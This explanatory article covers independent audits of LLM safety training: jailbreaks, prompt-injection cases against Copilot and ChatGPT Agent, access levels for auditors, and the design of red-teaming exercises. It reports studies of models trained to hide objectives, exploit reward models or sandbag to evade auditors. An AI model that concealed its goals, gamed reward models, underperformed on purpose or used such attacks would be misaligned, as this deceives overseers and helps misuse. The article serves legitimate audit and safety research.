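# Independent robustness audits of safety training in large language models

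## What is an independent robustness audit of safety training?

An independent robustness audit of safety training is a test in which people from outside an AI company try, using methods they choose themselves, to make the company's language model do what it was trained not to do. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is software that produces text, and increasingly operates other software, by predicting what should come next. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with things like making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network, and they make public claims about how well this training resists attempts to get around it. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (inputs that get around a model's protections) than the model before it. An independent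 audit would let people outside OpenAI check that claim.

Safety training is only one of the protections around a model, which are usually called safeguards. Developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for suspicious use. An outsider who attacks a finished product faces all of these safeguards at once, and how far they can test each one separately depends on the access the developer grants.

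### How a model acquires its refusals

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they feed the model an enormous quantity of writing and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The pretrained model has learned a good deal about chemistry and computer security, but it doesn't consistently refuse to discuss either. Given a dangerous question, it continues the text the way similar text usually continues, which may well be with an answer.

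Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example requests and the answers it wants, then trains the model further until its own answers resemble them. Some of the requests are harmful, such as a user asking for an email that poses as a bank to collect customers' passwords. The example answer to that request is a refusal, with an offer to explain how to recognise such emails. With enough of these examples, the model starts to decline similar requests that were not among them.

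Writing good answers by hand is slow, though, and choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one. So developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to the same request, people mark the ones they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The main model then answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also use a language model, guided by written principles, to make some of the comparisons in place of people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists human-feedback training among the foundational techniques for modern models, and notes that developers use it to make models less harmful as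 well as more helpful.

### Why the training can give way

A safety-trained model will usually refuse someone who asks plainly for the bank email. But the training examples and human comparisons cover a limited number of requests, most of which resemble what people ordinarily type. An attacker can reword a request, or approach it gradually over a long conversation, so that little of the training data resembles it.

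The reward model has its own weaknesses because it only approximates what people would have preferred. If it scores some kind of harmful answer too highly, training on its scores will fail to discourage that answer and may even encourage it. *ARES* (2026), a method for finding and fixing failures in this kind of training, repairs the reward model first because its blind spots would otherwise pass into any model trained on its scores.

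Safety training also usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that adversarial testing often finds "only shallow modifications" from behavioural training, with the harmful capabilities still accessible. In an early experiment, reported in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) put harmful questions to four publicly available models, first without any disguise and then with fairly basic attacks. Without an attack, most of the models complied at relatively low rates, although one answered up to 28% of a privately written set. With the attacks, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question.

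An attack might work only by scrambling the model, so that it agrees to help but produces nonsense. To check for this, the staff gave the models harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, with and without the attack, and saw no substantial drop in correct answers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody graded the harmful answers themselves for accuracy, but it suggests that the models had retained their knowledge and that safety training had mostly changed when they would provide it. Those models are long out of date, but auditors still look for the gap between behaviour on plain requests and behaviour under attack.

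### A few terms

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The testers may be subject experts, crowdworkers (people hired online for individual tasks) or other language models. Developers routinely red-team their own products, so calling a test red-teaming does not mean it was independent.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training or filters should have withheld. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. It worries auditors far more than a jailbreak that works on only one question, because whoever has it can reuse it for other questions.

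The judge is a person, a classifier or another language model that reads each response and decides whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If testers make 200 attempts and the judge counts 30 as successful, the rate is 15%. The same model can have quite a different rate if the judge is stricter, or if the attacker gets five tries per question instead of one.

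### Checking a claim and attacking it

Outsiders do several jobs for AI developers, most of which are called audits. The Frontier Model Forum sorts these jobs by function. In confirmation, the outsider examines how the developer ran its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness work, the outsider tests the safety claim using different methods from the developer's. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or extra help that the developer needs, as when a biosecurity specialist designs tests for the company's internal team.

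OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor hired to confirm that result, rather than to test the model's robustness, would ask for the prompts, the exact version of the model and the scoring rules, then rerun the tests to see whether the score was the same. The assessor might also review the tests without rerunning them, checking whether they include the kinds of attack that matter and whether the score supports the company's conclusion. The Forum counts both as confirmation, along with a broader review of all the reasoning that led from the test results to the decision to release.

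Suppose a different assessor sets aside OpenAI's test set, spends two weeks devising attacks, and finds one that works on nearly every hacking request. The 91.5% could still be an accurate score on OpenAI's test set, which did not include that attack. A developer's test set is almost unavoidably weighted towards attacks the developer already knows about. OpenAI, for example, describes using regression testing to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. The case for a robustness audit is that such testing, though sensible, cannot show what happens when somebody tries a new kind of attack.

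The Forum further divides robustness work into open-ended assessment, where outsiders use their own methods to measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and adversarial testing, where they try to break the safeguards. An audit of safety training is mainly adversarial testing. The Forum's scheme also requires less independence than the word "third-party" suggests, perhaps because the Forum's members are developers. It allows a developer's own staff to do open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that ran the original tests, and it lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep their assessments go.

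UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent testing as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. It says the science is too young for a completed audit to certify that a system is safe.

### The wider meaning of "audit"

Many people who work on AI policy want "audit" to mean much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. The paper uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or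 of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both, and an audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment that ends in a stated degree of assurance.

Such an audit would cover four kinds of risk: misuse by outsiders, which is the main concern of jailbreak testing; unintended behaviour by the AI system; failures of information security; and harms that come from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

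The scope is this wide because a finding can be correct about the thing tested but misleading about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may run many versions of a model at once, and an auditor who finds the public chatbot well defended has learned little about a custom version with fewer guardrails. Settings also change, so a filter that was strict during the test may be looser a month later. And if thieves copy the model's weights, they can run it without any of the company's filters or monitoring.

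Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing does not yet exist by this standard. They put the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. As one of the first examples, they cite a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Most of what people call audits today are tests of a model. Specialist firms such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test resistance to jailbreaks, but outside assessors seldom examine whether a company would notice someone splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

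On the narrower question of whether refusals hold, testing the model can be enough to show that they don't. A universal jailbreak that works on the public product refutes a claim of robustness, even if the auditor has seen none of the company's internal documents. Showing that refusals do hold is much harder, and the extra access matters for that.

### From crowdworkers to governments

Large-scale red-teaming of language models began before outside auditing. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), crowdworkers produced about 40,000 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights). The researchers had built the models themselves, so this was not an outside audit, but they released the data so that others could repeat and improve on the work. They also identified human-feedback training as their most promising safety measure. Other researchers were already using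 language models to write the attacks, and automated attacks have since been run on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it used more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

Governments began taking part in these audits in 2023 and 2024. UK AISI started building its testing team in November 2023. In May 2024 it published results from tests run that April, which it described as its first technical publication. It used colours in place of the models' names and shared the detailed findings with each developer. It went on to test models before release and agreed to work jointly with its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Safeguards have improved since then, but unevenly. UK AISI later reported that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak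 as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

Private evaluators took on more of the work over the same years. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", though NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found no common standards for how evaluators and companies should work together. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments inside the company. Judging by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, much of that work concerns whether models act against their developers' intentions, which overlaps only partly with resistance to jailbreaks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee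 level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo speaks to.

### One audit from agreement to retest

The best-documented example of the whole cycle comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which is the developer's own account. Under a voluntary agreement, UK AISI began in May 2025 to attack the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks and filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its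 policies and retrained some of its classifiers, and then the testers attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week through the product releases in July and August. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system was still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user first.

The last step does not always happen. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying whether the final safeguards worked.

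## Which safety components can an outsider test, and with what access?

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a commercial chatbot. Finding out which protections worked and which failed is harder, because most run on the developer's servers, where users can't see them, and the developer applied some during training.

When a user sends a message, an input filter (usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text) may check it first. The model then receives the message with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product. An output filter may check the model's answer before the user sees it, and monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns in the account's history. The reward model and the human feedback behind it are not used in this process, although they helped determine how the model responds.

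| Component | What failure looks like | What a test measures | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model gives harmful help | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Queries with the filters off, plus a version without safety training for comparison |
| Trained ranking of instructions | The model obeys a user over the developer, or a web page over both | Share of conflicts in which the wrong instruction wins | Control of the developer's instructions and of the documents the model reads |
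| Reward model and feedback data | A harmful answer scores higher than a safe one | How often the scores and the raters' choices match an independent judgement | The reward model, samples of the comparisons, and the raters' instructions |
| System prompt | An instruction is missing, or a user talks the model out of it | Change in behaviour with and without the prompt | The text of the prompt and permission to edit it |
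| Input and output filters | Harmful text gets through, or harmless text doesn't | Rates of misses and false alarms | The filters' decisions or scores |
| Account monitoring and bans | A persistent attacker keeps the account | Attempts and time before a ban | Test accounts with bans switched on, plus the developer's logs |

### Testing the components

Refusals are the easiest of these to test. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card (a report published with a new model) for a product that can act on a user's behalf, describes a typical method. Language models check the answers for anything unsafe under OpenAI's policies. One of the two sets of prompts consists of long conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI deliberately made that set harder, so a lower score on it doesn't mean that the model has got worse. An outsider can run a similar test on a public product, but the product's filters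 will also affect the answers.

Developers also train models to rank the instructions they receive. The developer's instructions should override the user's, and text that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email, shouldn't count as an instruction. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. Their example is an attack that researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered in 2025, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365's Copilot leak private data. The Copilot user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

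To test only the ranking of instructions, an auditor writes two conflicting instructions and counts how often the model follows the wrong one. Tests on finished products usually measure more than this. When US CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it combined two conventional software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. The whole chain worked about half the time, according to OpenAI, and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The 50% rate measures the product's security at the time of the test, not how often the model alone would obey hidden instructions.

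A system prompt is simple to test if the developer discloses it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who has the prompt may be able to tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it didn't know the answer or because the prompt forbade answering.

For filters, the most important access is to their decisions. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI direct access to its classifiers' scores, which the testers used to refine their attacks (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Filters can share the weaknesses of the models they protect. For example, some of the successful attacks on Anthropic's early classifiers were prompt injections aimed at the classifiers themselves.

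Searching for a jailbreak sets off many account-monitoring warnings, and a working ban system would end the search early. OpenAI therefore switched off bans for UK AISI in 2025, which made the search more efficient but left the bans untested. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account, but this is inferred from the number of warnings because nobody observed a ban. A direct test would leave the bans on, give the auditors ordinary accounts and record how far they got.

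### Which layer stopped the attack?

A black-box test of a finished product measures all the layers together. If a harmful request fails, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the request, or the model may not have known the answer. The wording of the reply can hint at the cause, but a product may show the same message in each case.

Suppose that in a hypothetical audit, an auditor makes 200 attempts on a finished product and 8 succeed, a success rate of 4%. This result does not by itself show that the safety training is robust. The developer then supplies three more configurations, and the auditor repeats the same attempts on each.

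| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 90% | 6% |
| With safety training | 30% | 4% |

With no protection, 90% of the attempts succeed, so about one in ten fails for some other reason, such as a gap in the model's knowledge. Safety training alone lowers the success rate to 30%, which is still far above the 4% that the auditor first saw.

The filters alone reduce attack success to 6%, and adding safety training lowers it by only another two percentage points, because the filters already stop most of the attacks that the training would stop. Without filters, the same training lowers success by 60 points, so a single figure for its contribution would be misleading. The 30% success rate with training alone matters most if thieves copy the weights or the developer sells a version with weaker filters.

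Even with all four results, an auditor who repeats the attacks that failed against the full product may overestimate the bare model's robustness, because an attacker who knows that the filters are off would use different attacks. The version without safety training may also differ from the public model in other ways, depending on how the developer made it.

Developers have already supplied this sort of access. Anthropic gave government testers models with protections ranging from none to the full set, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. OpenAI disabled selected safeguards so that UK AISI could probe parts of the system separately. It also shared its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve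 model security* that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both companies described these arrangements as voluntary.

### Why feedback is the hardest component to audit

An auditor can turn a filter off and run the test again, but cannot remove a group of human ratings from a model that has already learned from them. To measure the effect of those ratings, the developer would have to train another model without them, which is expensive, and the new model might differ for unrelated reasons.

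A bad answer is also hard to trace to its cause in training. If a model gives dangerous advice whenever a user claims to be a doctor, the raters may have trusted such claims too readily. They may instead have judged correctly but seen too few examples, so that the reward model learned the wrong rule. Or the reward model may have been fine, and the main model found an unusual kind of answer that scored well. The finished model would behave the same way in all three cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the comparisons, the raters' instructions and the reward model, and ideally copies of the main model from different stages of training.

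An auditor checking raters' judgments needs a defensible standard for what the ratings should have been before counting any errors. A filter that passes instructions for making a nerve agent has plainly failed, but reasonable doctors might disagree about whether a rater was wrong to prefer a cautious answer about medication to a detailed one.

Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have shared more than broad descriptions of its training data, such as the topics it had included or left out.

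### A search for a planted flaw

One experiment shows how much the training data can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

The model's objective was to exploit what it believed reward models prefer, whether or not the result was good for the user. The researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about these preferences, including, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective, so the teams couldn't find it just by asking.

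Between them, the four teams studied the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. Marks and colleagues reported that three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, concludes that success relied heavily on samples of that data.

This is good evidence that auditors should ask for training data, but it comes from one model and four teams. The unsuccessful team may have differed from the others in skill or luck as well as in access. The data was also unusually informative. Marks and colleagues had taught the model false beliefs using documents that described those beliefs, so a team that searched the data could find the flaw written out. An accidental flaw in human feedback would probably be a faint pattern across thousands of comparisons, with no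 document describing it.

*Diff Mining* later recovered some of the same false beliefs. The method compares the scores that two versions of a model, one with the training in question and one without, give to possible next words. The words whose scores rose most hint at what the training taught. Several of the top results were "AI", the common theme of the 52 beliefs. An auditor could therefore learn something about the training without seeing the data, provided that the developer supplied both versions of the model and their scores. However, the method brought out different beliefs depending on the text used for the comparison.

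### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. The auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, and the obvious guesses tend to miss unusual failures such as jailbreaks. The auditor also can't study a filter apart from the model. And a developer who knows roughly what the test contains can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

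An auditor with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output and use this to search for successful attacks much more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also attack the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) without finding an input that would produce the same effect. Casper and colleagues argue that if the model still behaves safely, the auditor has stronger grounds for confidence than a test with typed messages could give. A failure is harder to interpret, because ordinary users can't change the activations directly.

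White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can try many conversations and find no flattery, but the model might still flatter the user in the next one. If a white-box auditor could show that the model's activations contain no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for adjusting its answers.

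"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These materials are not part of the running model, but an auditor can use them to decide where to look. Feedback data also belongs to this category.

In the reply *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will repair the system should find the faulty part. On this view, someone who did both would have a conflict of interest, because they might prefer to find the problems they could fix. Mathbabe also rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess at inputs, since their audits can use the full record of how a system has treated real people.

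That last argument works less well for jailbreaks than for a hiring or medical algorithm, where the past cases include the people whose treatment is at issue. The jailbreak that matters may be one that nobody has tried, so it would be missing from the historical data. The point about repairs is stronger, but a developer who claims that its safety training is robust is making a claim about one component, and an auditor can't check that claim without separating the component from the rest of the system.

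Even auditors with full internal access need to test the finished product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, in part because the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice.

There is also some evidence that white-box tools are less useful than their advocates expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each trained to have and conceal one of 14 unwanted behaviours. In each attempt, an AI investigator had up to ten guesses to identify a model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which another language model wrote a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools gave a modest improvement on some of the easier models, but one of them, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest,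 reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The researchers found that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored a helpful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A more capable investigator might do better with the same access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models in which only 7 reliably showed their intended behaviour. That check used a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, for comparison, while the success rates above come from models based on Llama 3.3 70B, so it is more a reason for caution about the collection than a refutation of the result.

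Black-box methods also failed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which asked auditors to identify models that were hiding their abilities. Models trained to imitate a weaker one could defeat these methods. The auditors did somewhat better once they could train the models themselves, but they still got most of the models wrong. These experiments are decent evidence for giving auditors several kinds of access, but they give little reason to assume that white-box access will be enough.

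### Three levels of access

Much useful access falls between "black-box" and "white-box". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, mainly for tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels specify what the auditor can do with the model and what the developer must disclose.

At Access Level 1, the auditor works only with inputs and outputs, but can use several versions of the system. These include a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and versions with the filters switched on or off. The auditor can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The developer supplies the system prompt, a list of its safeguards and figures on how well the filters perform. An auditor at this level, the lowest, could therefore obtain all four results in the invented example, while a member of the public with black-box access could obtain only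 one.

At Access Level 2, the auditor can also fine-tune the model on data of their choice and see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. Access Level 3 adds full access to activations and filters, along with the filters' thresholds and the datasets used for safety training. Those datasets are the closest thing to feedback data in the scheme, and none of its three levels lists the reward model.

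Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, appropriate may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should be able to do in each case. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to Levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

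The match is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and parts of it are inferred. For example, the Code requires developers to provide the model versions with the fewest safety measures for use in monitoring after release. They reason that evaluators should get the same versions for a full risk assessment, because the security risks and costs would be similar. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

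In practice, access has not followed the levels neatly. Anthropic has shared both unprotected models, which belong to Level 1, and classifier scores, which belong to Level 2. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could provide Level 2 access now. They said that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

### The case for restricting access

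Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. They can't recall a model once someone has copied it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. More limited access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry one firm's secrets to another.

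The report by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets these risks out in a matrix that rates most combinations of access type and security failure type as low, medium or high. The table below lists the high ratings.

| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Jailbreaks |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
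| Changing weights or safety controls | Tampering; jailbreaks; use of the model to cause harm; access that continues after the audit |
| System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that continues after the audit |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after the audit |

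A high rating means that the access is a main route to the failure, which would be much harder to cause without it. The rating does not measure how likely the failure is. For example, ordinary prompting is rated high for jailbreaks, but every customer can already prompt the model, so the rating is little reason to keep auditors out. The ratings draw on published research, known incidents and workshops with specialists, including some from frontier labs. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They recommend protections suited to each type of access rather than a blanket restriction.

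Other industries routinely use many of those protections, such as logging each session, vetting staff and making passwords expire when the audit ends. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave, or having them work in a secure room at the company. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. They also argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than its auditors to take secrets to a competitor. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build a secure interface that is flexible enough for a thorough audit.

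Some protections would also limit audits. Hurel and colleagues suggest defending against jailbreaks by restricting access to the components used for human feedback, which are already the hardest for an outsider to examine. OpenAI said in a statement on cyber evaluations that it will review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards. If it grants fewer of these requests, auditors will find it harder to separate the effects of its safety training from those of its filters.

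## How is a red-teaming exercise designed?

An auditor starts by turning a vague safety claim into one that a test could show to be false. No test could contradict the claim that a chatbot "resists misuse", because it doesn't specify who is misusing the chatbot, for what purpose or how hard they try. A testable version is "a person with no training in chemistry, working alone for a week, can't get useful help with making a nerve agent". From this, the auditor can work out who should attack the system, what they should ask for and how long they should have.

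UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out a five-step procedure for developers. An outside auditor can also use the developers' answers to decide what to attack.

1. State safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, into something the safeguards must prevent. It should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
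2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists system safeguards (which stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour), access safeguards (which keep attackers out altogether) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the others working over time).
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The evidence may include red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
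4. Establish a plan for regular assessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, which UK AISI would like outsiders to criticise and, perhaps with parts removed, the public to read.

These steps don't specify numbers, such as how many hours of attack are enough, and no international manual does so yet. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but its *Best Practice* covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and excludes safeguard testing.

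### Who is the attacker?

The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, time and access they have. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS advised the American standards agency to treat threat modelling as essential for deciding where to focus red-teaming.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the design of a red-teaming exercise for a hypothetical developer. Three of its six authors work at UK AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The attacker in this example has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards,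 does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold.

The design of a test depends on which attackers it is meant to simulate. IAPS also recommends simulating adversaries who are well funded and persistent. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on sophisticated attackers when few people can use a model, and also considering what unsophisticated users might achieve through persistence when many can. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took specialists six hours to develop, so we can't infer from it how long a novice would have needed. But a novice might be able to use the jailbreak immediately if someone published it.

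Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, so that the test is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. The developer in their example hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for succeeding. None of them holds shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The testers can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

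Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving the red team further advantages, such as telling them exactly how the safeguards work or loosening their thresholds, since a real attacker might put in much more effort. A system that withstands this has passed a harder test than the public version would face. If a system fails with loosened thresholds, though, the testers still need to try the attack at the normal settings.

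### What do the testers ask for?

In the safety case, specialists in the threat divide the harmful project into stages and write requests for each, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. Each request describes information to obtain, and the testers can reword it or split it up. The people who build the safeguards never see the requests, because they could then make the safeguards work on those requests without improving them against others.

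A well-made list of this kind could help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues let the developer substitute less dangerous requests if it can show that they are a fair replacement, for instance because it trained its safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. However, the answers to these substitutes may be online, so a tester might submit an answer that didn't come from the model.

The answers that successful attacks produce can themselves be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to have confidentiality agreements, access controls and strict data-handling rules before they receive sensitive access. An auditor should also decide in advance who may read the answers, when to delete them, and whom to call if the model produces something worse than expected.

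Somebody has to judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker. A language model can write confident, well-organised chemistry instructions that wouldn't work. A tester without chemistry training might count them as a success, while a chemist would notice that one step was impossible. A layperson might also dismiss an answer as vague when it contains the one fact an attacker was missing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) therefore urged developers to include subject-matter experts in red-teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such experts can also identify specialised attacks that a standard test would miss, but few people combine this knowledge with skill at testing AI.

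Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would have given without safeguards. This comparison avoids crediting the safeguards for an unhelpful answer when the model could not have given a better one without them.

An expert attacker has an unfair advantage over a novice, because the expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, while a novice might act on it and lose weeks. To reproduce the novice's disadvantage, the auditor could withhold the correct answers from the testers and penalise each wrong submission heavily. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers resubmit without penalty, up to once every five minutes, as Anthropic had done in a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). This makes the testers' task easier than a novice's, so the test is more cautious but less realistic.

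### How much effort is enough?

The attack budget limits the people, hours, queries and money that go into the attack. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight, so a limit on queries restricts it more than a limit on hours. The reverse can be true for a person, who may spend a whole morning thinking about ten attempts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue against tightly limiting an attacker's computing power. They say a defence should not count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for their question, which was whether a defence can be broken at all. If a developer claims only that novices will fail, an auditor needs to measure how much effort a break takes.

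For this reason, Clymer and colleagues plot the cumulative number of requests each tester has fulfilled over time, rather than reducing the exercise to a pass or a fail. One tester might fulfil a few requests early and then make no progress, while another fulfils none for three weeks and then finds a universal jailbreak.

The design also accounts for account bans without losing the testers. During the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods that the team can't use but a criminal could.

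The stopping rule sets when the attack ends. Without one, an auditor who wanted a particular result could get a pass by stopping after a week with no successful attacks, or a failure by continuing until an attack succeeded. A fixed rule also helps an honest auditor resist extending the exercise when a tester seems close to succeeding.

### From hours to an estimate of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether twenty or two hundred hours of resistance would make much difference to the danger. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with what they call an uplift model. It compares the expected harm in a year if the assistant didn't exist, if it existed without safeguards, and if it had them. In each case the expected harm is

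R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral averages that chance over all attackers, including those who give up early.

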